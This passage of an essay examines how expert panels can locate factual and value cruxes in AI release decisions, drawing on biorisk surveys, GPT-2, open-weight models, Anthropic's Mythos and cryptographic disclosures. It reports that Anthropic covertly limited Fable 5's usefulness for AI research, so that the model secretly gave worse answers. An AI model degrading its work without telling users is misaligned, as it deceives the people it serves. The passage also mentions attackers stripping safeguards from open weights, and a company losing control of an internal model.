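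The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the question of open weights in a 2025 study of biological risk, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected models to match such a team after 2030, but the institute reported that one had apparently done so by April 2025.

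The panel also considered two sets of safeguards. One would limit open weights and make it harder to trick models into ignoring their restrictions. The other would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%, only slightly above the original figure. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the original figure, 14% with the new AI capabilities, and 4% with those capabilities and both sets of safeguards.

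The 0.4% figure is for the safeguards in combination, so it doesn't show how much the limits on open weights contribute. Two experts who agree on the figure could therefore disagree about releasing a model's weights. If DNA screening provides most of the protection, a committee could support releasing the weights once screening is in force. If a determined attacker can get around the screening, keeping the weights closed matters more.

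A median can also rise fivefold without most experts expecting a fivefold increase. Suppose five experts initially estimate a risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 2% and 5%. If only the middle expert changes their estimate, to 1.5%, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5% even though the other four expect no effect from AI. To find the crux, an organiser needs to compare each expert's two estimates.

Even complete agreement on the medians would not settle the value judgment. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. One committee member may think that faster medical research would save more lives than that. Another may refuse to accept a higher chance of an epidemic in exchange for a larger number of separate benefits, even if those benefits would save more lives on average.

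### What a single probability conceals

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that single probabilities conceal ignorance. An estimate of 1.5% looks the same in a table whether the forecaster studied a long record of similar events or picked a number that seemed suitably small because a form required one.

Two experts can give the same estimate but differ in how much they expect new evidence to change it, which matters when a committee can still gather evidence. Suppose Fay and Gus both estimate the risk of releasing a model's weights at 1.5%. Fay has considered the available evidence and doesn't expect to learn much more. Gus thinks the risk is 0.1% if growing a dangerous virus takes hands-on skill that a model can't teach, and 2.9% if it doesn't, and considers these equally likely. If the committee would release the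 weights at any risk below 2%, both estimates favour release. But a laboratory study of that skill might change Gus's vote and probably wouldn't change Fay's. Since nobody can recall open weights, Gus has a good reason to wait for the study.

Asking experts for ranges, as SaferAI did with IDEA's four-part question, helps show how much they trust their own estimates. The Delphi panellists could spread their probability over five levels of harm, which showed their uncertainty about how severe the harm would be but not how much they trusted their own probabilities. Several said their ratings for AI welfare reflected uncertainty about the question, which readers could not have learned from the numbers alone.

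Panels can still ask for probabilities despite CSET's argument. A committee has to decide anyway, and words such as "significant" can conceal just as much as numbers, as Sherman Kent found with his analysts. But each probability should come with a range and a short account of what would change it, which for Gus is the crux.

### Simulated experts

One of SaferAI's models can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and cybersecurity, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in place of people. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 generate profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, such as someone who leads mock attacks on large companies. They then had a language model answer in each role and averaged the answers.

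The simulated experts passed several basic tests. Their risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI could solve and changed sensibly with the attacker's skill and the target's defences. When Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Scalable Delphi, a method published in February 2026, adds rounds in which simulated experts share their reasons and revise their answers. Its panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with real benchmark results, which is good evidence that the panels can tell harder tasks from easier ones. However, a correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. It would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true value. The correlations also don't directly show how well the panels would estimate the chance that criminals will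 attack a hospital, since no benchmark measures that.

A simulated panel is even harder to trust when the aim is to locate disagreement. In one of SaferAI's tests, its answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, in both trend and reasoning. That is a good result if the aim is a plausible estimate, but a panel that matches only one group would do little to explain why the two groups differed.

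The five profiles also share one underlying model, so they may share its blind spots. If all five answer 10%, that could be one opinion repeated five times. Any disagreement may come from the profiles themselves, which the researchers made detailed to encourage variety. Cruxes also differ from person to person. A simulated critic of open weights can produce a convincing list of cruxes, but the real critic may not share any of them and hasn't agreed to be bound by the answers.

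Simulated experts could still help before a human panel meets. They can quickly suggest steps that the organisers have left out and point out ambiguous questions. They may also suggest real points of dispute. In another comparison, the simulated experts were much more sceptical than the human ones about how useful a model would be to attackers if it solved every task in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition problems. A promising question for a human panel is whether success in competitions carries over to real attacks. The organisers could record which step the simulated experts predict people will disagree about most, and compare it with the human panel's first private estimates.

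## What past release and publication disputes turned on

In five disputes since 2011, people had to decide whether to release or publish something, unlike a panel that only estimates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Many of them explained in public what worried them and what might reassure them, which gives some idea of whether they differed over facts, values or words.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

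In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. The board unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full and advised the journals to leave out details that would help someone copy the work. In late March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

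The case for withholding rested on how deadly the virus was. By January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some scientists thought this 59% rate was too high because it left out mild cases. But an airborne strain would have been extremely dangerous even at a tenth of that rate, so the rate probably wasn't a crux. Supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, and that countries would cooperate against a pandemic only if they shared information freely.

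The two groups on the board explained their votes in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and airborne. They added that instructions for building a virus with both properties should stay out of Fouchier's paper. The minority thought his airborne viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain. They accepted Kawaoka's paper partly because he had used less virulent strains. Both groups therefore wanted to withhold instructions for making a deadly airborne flu, but they had an empirical disagreement about whether Fouchier's paper contained them.

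Part of the dispute may have been over how to define the virus's danger. Fouchier said he had never seen severe disease in ferrets that caught the virus through the air, although a high dose placed directly in their airways could be highly lethal, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported. Board members who accepted every result in the paper could still write opposite findings, because one might judge the virus by airborne infection and call it mild while another judged it by the high dose and called it as dangerous as the original.

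The board also split over the benefits. The minority pointed out that wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told one of the minority, Michael Osterholm, that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance without major new resources. The organisers could have tested this by asking the people who ran surveillance programmes what they would do with a list of mutations, but Osterholm complained that the board heard from none of them.

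It is hard to say what changed the majority's minds, because the board received unpublished data, a new government policy on risky research and a classified briefing along with the revised papers. Keim, the acting chair, told the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012) that the briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences.

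Another member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) quotes him as saying that the board "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sending the missing details to those who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. A member who preferred a redacted paper to full publication, and full publication to suppression, would vote for full publication once redaction became impossible, without having changed any belief about the virus.

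Osterholm thought the meeting's organisers had steered the result. In a leaked letter, he called the agenda one-sided and objected that the experts on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves (CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). According to the same article, an official at the National Institutes of Health replied that some of Osterholm's charges rested on misunderstandings and that he hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Whoever was right, an organiser who chooses the speakers can influence a panel even if its members vote freely.

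Later events have not settled who was right about the papers. Nobody is known to have used them in an attack, but the minority never claimed that an attack was certain. If publication had created a 1% chance of misuse each year, the chance of no misuse in fourteen years would still be 87%. The government meanwhile turned to the earlier decision of whether to do such research at all. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a year-long voluntary halt to the experiments, a pause in federal funding from 2014, and a series of policies for reviewing such research before it begins. Most of the ways to limit the risk are gone by the time a finished paper reaches a journal.

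### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had far less evidence of danger in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was releasing only a small version because people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI also admitted it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

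In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) called for OpenAI to release the model at once. He argued that society should publicise deceptive technologies, because people who know about Photoshop are more likely to doubt photographs, but restrict destructive ones, since knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. He also found the model's writing too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious person. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

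The opposing essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Both essays treat deception as bad but differ over whether readers will become sceptical quickly enough. An experiment could partly answer this empirical question by warning some readers about the model and not others.

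In August OpenAI said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version it was publishing that day, could change its plan to release the full GPT-2 model. It already knew that in one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious in general, but it went ahead with the August release.

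By November the partners had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. The medium version from May had scored 6.07, so the last release looked safe partly because most of the increase in credibility since May had already come with OpenAI's August release.

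Many people in the GPT-2 dispute were arguing about the precedent rather than the model's dangers. CSET recalls that people in AI policy largely welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model at first as practice for handling riskier research, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially dangerous. Many machine-learning researchers saw it as a publicity stunt that damaged academic openness. Proof that GPT-2 was harmless would not have changed the mind of someone who wanted the practice. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

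The clearest change of mind came from Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He asked publicly for arguments that might prove him wrong, talked to OpenAI and others, and decided not to publish. In his *Addendum* he reported that his copy was much weaker than the original. On one standard test, where lower is better, it scored 43.79 to the original's 18.67. But he considered its strength unimportant to his main argument and thought publishing even a weak copy would undermine his message. His crux therefore seems to have been whether researchers should respect each other's caution, rather than how dangerous his model was.

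Leahy's restraint didn't keep such a model out of circulation. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their replication (*OpenGPT-2*) before OpenAI released its own. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor most willing to act decides for everyone. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI both held back large models of their own that year, so OpenAI's example had some influence.

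Nobody has shown that GPT-2 did serious harm after November 2019. That supports Zhang's view of the model. It doesn't necessarily support his view of the policy, because readers and researchers had nine months to prepare. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Open weights and the argument over marginal risk

Both sides in the dispute over open weights often accept that a model could help a criminal. Defenders of release ask how much the model adds to what the criminal could already do. This argument, known as marginal risk, is strong when an equally good model is already available, because releasing another then makes little difference.

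The argument is weaker when developers release models one after another. Suppose a rule allows any open model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 2 percentage points over the best existing open model. Ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 1.5 points. Every release obeys the rule, but an attacker who began with a 5% chance of success now has a 20% chance. If the rule had kept the original tools as its baseline, it would have blocked the second release.

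A fixed baseline also has a problem, because a developer who withholds a model can't stop others from publishing. Withholding it prevents only three months of extra harm if a competitor will release an equally capable model in three months, but could prevent much more if the competitor would follow the developer's example and hold back too. So two people who have the same values and expect the same harm from each model can disagree about a release if they forecast competitors' behavior differently.

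The Carnegie Endowment brought people from AI companies, universities and campaign groups to Bellagio in Italy for several days in April 2024. The resulting statement by Bateman and colleagues listed seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions. The signatories agreed that open and closed models both had a place, that some future models might need tighter control, and that they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this last judgment tentative because methods for measuring a model's overall impact were still poor.

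The meeting was a structured discussion without numerical estimates, and the participants did not publish private answers from before and after it, so nobody can measure how far it brought them together. They also noted that the debate had begun to calm down in the preceding months. The wording of their statement left room for large differences. Someone who expected one future model in a hundred to need tighter control could sign the sentence about "a select subset", and so could someone who expected every leading model to need it within two years, just as Sherman Kent's analysts had all signed "serious possibility".

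The statement was better at identifying what the dispute turned on. It classed risk tolerance as a value judgment and also recorded a disagreement about evidence. Some people hoped that better tests would show how close models were to a danger zone, while others expected disputes over where that zone was to continue even with better tests. A panel could ask about this before commissioning a test, because members of the second group may not accept the result as decisive.

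OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

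These results contributed to the decision to release, and a score above the threshold would presumably have delayed or prevented it. gpt-oss is therefore a rare case in which a developer identified a factual crux and investigated it before release. The test used both an absolute limit and a comparison with rival models, so it partly avoided the problem of the ten developers. The test didn't show whether the absolute limit was in the right place, which depends on values. It also measured only what attackers could do with 2025 retraining methods, and the weights will still be available when better methods arrive.

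Other developers may not run such tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered system in which developers must demonstrate safety before opening more capable models. They also warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Bateman and colleagues' 2024 judgment was about models much weaker than today's, so it doesn't settle the question for new ones.

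In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a different objection, that American companies' use of Chinese open models was a security risk that would take years to undo. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes their report on companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that had adopted the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

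The chairs also recommended building up American open models. Criminals can download those as easily as Chinese ones, so misuse in general can't be the chairs' main concern. They were worried about depending on a rival country, and they would learn little about that from a test like OpenAI's. They might respond to an inspection for hidden weaknesses in the Chinese models, or to an estimate of how long replacing those models would take. Neither would sway someone who simply wants America to lead.

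### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said it was confident in its new guardrails. Goldman (2026), also in *Fortune*, noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

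The change has two obvious explanations. In the earlier score, benefit − w × p × H, the guardrails may have reduced p, or the planned listing may have increased the benefit to the company. Either would produce a release in June, so an outsider can't tell them apart from the timing. Tests of the guardrails by someone with no stake in the listing would be more informative.

Some of the criticism that followed concerned honesty. Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after complaints. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that one misplaced element could be damning for an otherwise comprehensive safety policy. A customer might accept a model that openly refuses a request but object to one that secretly gives a worse answer. Evidence that the limits prevented misuse wouldn't satisfy that customer, who wants to be told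 about them.

By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using a stronger model, "Model 2", which the company had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An analyst told Axios that a leading company that didn't pause internally would probably reach artificial general intelligence first. Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but not the risk that the company will lose control of it, and it may increase the company's lead. Withholding a model can therefore reassure someone worried about criminals but alarm someone worried about the company.

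OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a public split over how to manage risk between two companies preparing to sell shares. But the companies were judging different models with different safeguards, so the split doesn't show that they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

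On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause of his own. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. He also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026) led with this delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

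The condition for ending the release pause is factual, since testers can measure how often the filters fail, but deciding what failure rate is acceptable is a value judgment. If Anthropic published a limit, such as one success in 10,000 attempts by skilled attackers, outsiders could dispute the limit and the test results separately.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier essay by Amodei. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. No test result can answer this objection, even one showing that filters work perfectly, but an independent regulator with real power might change his position.

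People would still disagree if the government made the decision. When the suspension of an Anthropic model annoyed its customers in June, a legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if they believed that officials were acting on inaccurate tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. They disagree about how hard the problem is, which is an empirical question, and the November pause is too recent to have provided any evidence on it.

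### Weaknesses in cryptography

When AI finds a flaw in an encryption system, the decision to publish depends heavily on whether anyone uses the system. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

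The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key meant to take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64, making it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Publication was easy to defend because nobody was using HAWK yet, and silence might have let the flaw into a national standard. The best argument against publishing was that the method might help people attack other systems already in use.

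The same argument is harder to settle for RSA, an older system that protects much existing data and software. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude to break an 896-bit RSA challenge number. He warned that many organisations with large collections of AI chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). In November Google DeepMind announced two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. Publishing such results gives the owners of old keys reason to replace them, but it also helps attackers find weaknesses.

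A publisher and a critic could both want to minimise the number of successful attacks and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how soon someone else will find the flaw. Suppose owners need a year to replace their keys after a private warning. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds the flaw, there is a 72% chance that secrecy fails before the owners finish. If the monthly chance is 1%, that falls to 11%. Someone who believes the monthly chance is 10% will probably want to warn everyone now, while someone who believes it is 1% will prefer to tell the owners quietly.

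Some evidence on that speed favours early publication. Google tried to keep a quantum algorithm secret in March, but it stayed secret for only a few days. Many criminals and most governments could afford an attack like the one on HAWK, which costs $100,000. But one leaked algorithm is little evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered, and outsiders haven't heard about the secrets that have lasted.

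Governments may also want to keep a flaw secret so that they can read other countries' messages, which would give them a reason to stay silent even if they were certain that others would soon find it. A forecast could not resolve that dispute, because one side wants everyone to be secure and the other wants an advantage.

### Risk, authority and advantage

All five disputes involved marginal risk, but it did not carry the same weight in each.

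| Case | Main factual question | Dispute over who decides | Commercial or national advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Was Fouchier's virus both deadly and airborne? | A US board advised on research of concern to every country | Withholding might have damaged US relations abroad |
| GPT-2 | Would readers learn to distrust machine-written text? | One company set an example for a whole field | Critics suspected a publicity stunt |
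| Open weights | Would others soon release an equal model? | Each developer decides alone | Main issue for the House chairs |
| Mythos | Do the filters against misuse work? | Main issue for Karpf | Release soon after filing for a stock market listing |
| Cryptography | Would someone else soon find the flaw? | Finders decide for everyone who uses the system | Governments might exploit a secret flaw |

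Structured elicitation can help most with the questions in the second column. Several of them will have answers within months. One of them, how soon someone else will have the same thing, comes up in different forms in the disputes over GPT-2, open weights and cryptography. A company could record how long its past secrets lasted and use that record in its next forecast.

Forecasts are less useful for disputes over who should decide. A critic who thinks a company has no right to choose for the public will not be satisfied by proof that it chose well. The experts who refused to debate the safety of power lines had a related worry, that taking part would give their opponents standing. An organiser may need to settle who has authority over the decision before asking anyone to estimate its risks.

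People who want an advantage may have a reason to hide it, because "this model is dangerous" sounds better than "this model helps our competitor". They can also be sincere about the danger. One way to check is to ask whether they would accept the same risk from a company or country they favour. The House chairs answered that question when they called for more American open models.

### The limits of case histories

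The reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. In its official findings, the bird flu board called for a secure way to share sensitive details with those who need them, but it didn't say that the lack of one led it to reverse itself. Berns said so in an interview, without which a reader might take the reversal mainly for a response to new information. The other cases may have similar gaps, since fewer participants have spoken about what happened in private.

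People's actions after their stated conditions changed are better evidence of what a dispute turned on. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that a partner's findings could alter its plans, and then released the full model after one partner showed that extremists could exploit it. The finding may have been too weak to matter, or OpenAI may already have made up its mind. The record fits either explanation because OpenAI hadn't specified how bad a finding would have to be to change its plans.

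Hindsight affects the classification too. In February 2019 nobody knew how readers would react to fluent machine-written text, but the fear of GPT-2 is easy to call exaggerated now that much stronger models are in daily use. Classifying the disputes also takes judgment. Whether Fouchier's virus was "highly pathogenic" looks partly definitional here because of what he said about doses, but a virologist might treat it as a purely empirical question about the ferrets. Two analysts could classify the disputes independently, using documents written before the outcome, and publish how often they disagreed.

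The cases are also a biased sample. They became famous because people argued about them in public, which probably makes questions of authority and advantage look more common than they are in ordinary decisions. A laboratory that quietly withheld a result, or released one without complaint, left no public dispute to study. As with any release decision, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice, such as publishing the bird flu paper with redactions.

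## How a panel on one release decision could work

After the decisions on bird flu and GPT-2, outsiders had to reconstruct what people had really disagreed about. A panel could record this before a decision by combining methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company can release the weights now, release them after six months, or give access only to vetted users.

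Developers already face this choice. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay.

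### Fixing the options and the words

The organisers should start by writing down what each option involves. "After six months" could mean that the company will publish the weights on a set date whatever happens, or that it will decide again then. "Vetted users" might be allowed to download the weights, or only to send requests to the company's computers. If they can download the weights, a single leak would make the model available to anyone.

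The length of the delay needs a reason too. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK government estimate from July that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that is right, a model that matches today's best closed models might add little to what attackers could already download if it were released in six months. It would also add less to what defenders have.

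The organisers also have to say which attackers they mean. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that risk assessments routinely leave this implicit or inconsistent, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Attackers can also help each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which people without those skills can then download and run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

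### Who estimates and who sets the weights

The panel should include people who have argued for release, people who have argued against it, and people who would gain or suffer from it. Each camp could nominate its own members, so that the company doesn't choose its critics. Recruiting them may take a while. SaferAI approached 43 experts for its panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and nine accepted (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

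An expert who knows how hospital networks fail has no special right to decide how much risk patients should bear for other people's benefit. The company's directors may have the legal authority to decide, but the patients and small firms will live with the results. No elicitation method can settle who is entitled to weigh the risks against the benefits, so the organisers should get agreement on this before anyone gives an estimate.

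The panellists also state their own weights, but only after giving their final probabilities. The organisers use these weights to find out why the panellists disagree, not to make the decision.

### An invented panel of six

The people and numbers in this example are invented. Hana works for the developer and Ivan maintains open-source software, and both have argued for release. Jo, an AI safety researcher, and Maya, a former cybercrime investigator, have argued against it. Kemal runs security for a group of hospitals, and Lucia runs a small software firm. All six know enough about cybersecurity to make estimates.

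The catastrophe in question is an attack that shuts down emergency care at ten or more hospitals for a week. The panellists estimate the chance of one within two years if the company releases the weights now and if it never does, and the organisers subtract the second figure from the first to get p. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that everyone agrees on the size of the harm and the benefits, that waiting six months halves the added risk, and that vetting users cuts it by nine-tenths. A real panel would have to estimate these as well. With w as the weight on harm, the scores are:

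release now = 20 − w × p × 1,000

release after six months = 14 − w × p × 500

vetted users only = 6 − w × p × 100

A panellist's choice then depends on their weight multiplied by their probability in per cent. Releasing now scores highest if the product is below 1.2, waiting if it is between 1.2 and 2, and vetted access if it is above 2. To find the weights, the organisers ask each panellist for the highest probability at which they would still release now rather than wait. An answer of 1.2% means a weight of 1, and an answer of 0.2% means a weight of 6.

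The panel follows the IDEA protocol, with one extra private estimate after the facilitator has clarified the question:

| | Weight | First round | After clarification | Second round | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | Now |
| Ivan | 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | Now |
| Jo | 1 | 4% | 4% | 3% | Vetted users |
| Kemal | 6 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | Vetted users |
| Lucia | 2 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | Six months |
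| Maya | 1 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | Vetted users |

In the first round, the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. The facilitator asks what could make the risk so high, and Maya describes criminals passing around a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. Hana says she had counted only attackers who use the model as the company published it. Ivan, Kemal and Lucia had done the same. The organisers decide that modified copies count, and after the panellists revise their estimates, the highest is ten times the lowest.

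The panellists then share evidence. Kemal reports that most of his hospitals have already replaced the systems that criminals usually attack, and all six lower their estimates. The highest is now 7.5 times the lowest.

The panellists now disagree more about what to do, even though their estimates are much closer. On their first-round estimates, Kemal and Lucia would have joined Hana and Ivan in choosing immediate release, leaving eight opposed pairs. There are eleven by the end, because Kemal's and Lucia's objections had been hidden by the unclear wording of the question. An organiser who looked only at the spread of the estimates would have thought the panel was close to agreement.

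### Swapping numbers between eleven pairs

The organisers now run the swap test on each opposed pair. With three options, a swap can lead someone to choose an option that neither person had chosen, so the test needs a stricter rule. A pair is split on facts if swapping probabilities makes the two people exchange choices, and on values if swapping weights does. Otherwise, the organisers record it as split on both.

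| Split on | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Hana and Jo, Hana and Maya, Ivan and Jo, Ivan and Maya, Ivan and Lucia | 5 |
| Values | Hana and Kemal, Ivan and Kemal | 2 |
| Both | Lucia with each of Hana, Jo, Kemal and Maya | 4 |

Hana and Jo give the harm the same weight, so they differ only in their probabilities. Hana and Kemal both put the risk at 0.5%, but Kemal gives the harm six times the weight Hana does. The disagreement between Lucia and Jo is harder to classify. If they swapped probabilities, Lucia would move from a six-month delay to vetted access, but Jo would move past a six-month delay to immediate release.

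Jo and Kemal both want vetted access, but for different reasons. Jo thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely, while Kemal thinks it is unlikely but would be much worse than the others think. Evidence that such attacks are hard could change Jo's mind but probably not Kemal's.

### Choosing a test to run before the decision

Each panellist can propose a test that would finish before the decision. For each proposal, everyone privately estimates how likely each result is and how high they would consider the risk after seeing it. In this example, the most useful proposal is a two-week trial in which outside testers remove the model's safeguards and try to shut down a copy of a hospital's network.

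| | Chance that testers succeed | Risk if they succeed | Risk if they fail | Choice if they succeed | Choice if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 10% | 3.2% | 0.2% | Vetted users | Now |
| Ivan | 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% | Vetted users | Now |
| Jo | 60% | 4.6% | 0.6% | Vetted users | Now |
| Kemal | 5% | 2.4% | 0.4% | Vetted users | Vetted users |
| Lucia | 20% | 2.4% | 0.4% | Vetted users | Now |
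| Maya | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | Vetted users | Now |

Either result of the trial would change three of the six panellists' choices. If the testers succeed, all six will favour vetted access. If they fail, everyone except Kemal will favour immediate release, and the number of opposed pairs will fall from eleven to five. If the next best proposal, a survey of how many hospitals have repaired their systems, would change only Lucia's choice, the company should run the trial.

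Hana and Jo expect different results, so they have to agree beforehand on the testers' budget, the time limit and what counts as shutting the network down. Otherwise the side that loses can say the trial was too easy or too hard.

If the testers fail, more trials of the same kind may not help much, because Kemal would agree with the others if he adopted any of their weights. Whoever sets the weights then has to decide whether to give the harm as much weight as Kemal does. The company could also look for an option he would accept, such as letting hospitals use the model to check their own systems before it publishes the model weights. Z.ai did something similar for its security partners.

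### What to publish

The panel's report should include everyone's final estimates and ranges, the list of opposed pairs, the forecasts for the trial, and each side's reasons in its own words, even those only one person holds. For example, Kemal alone might argue that patients who lose emergency care get no share of what small firms save.

The report shouldn't turn the estimates into a single recommendation. The average of the six final estimates is about 1.3% and the median is 0.65%. A board that sets a weight of 1 would wait if it used the average and release now if it used the median. Leaving out either Jo's or Maya's estimate would bring the average below 1.2%, so one panellist could decide the outcome.

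SaferAI's team, Murray, Quarks and colleagues, likewise advised against using their exact numbers for decisions for the time being, but hoped that publishing them would help experts pinpoint where they disagree. They also found that one expert had given a figure three times lower than the estimate for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate. A facilitator should check for such mistakes before treating an unusual answer as a crux.

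### Fitting the panel into a month

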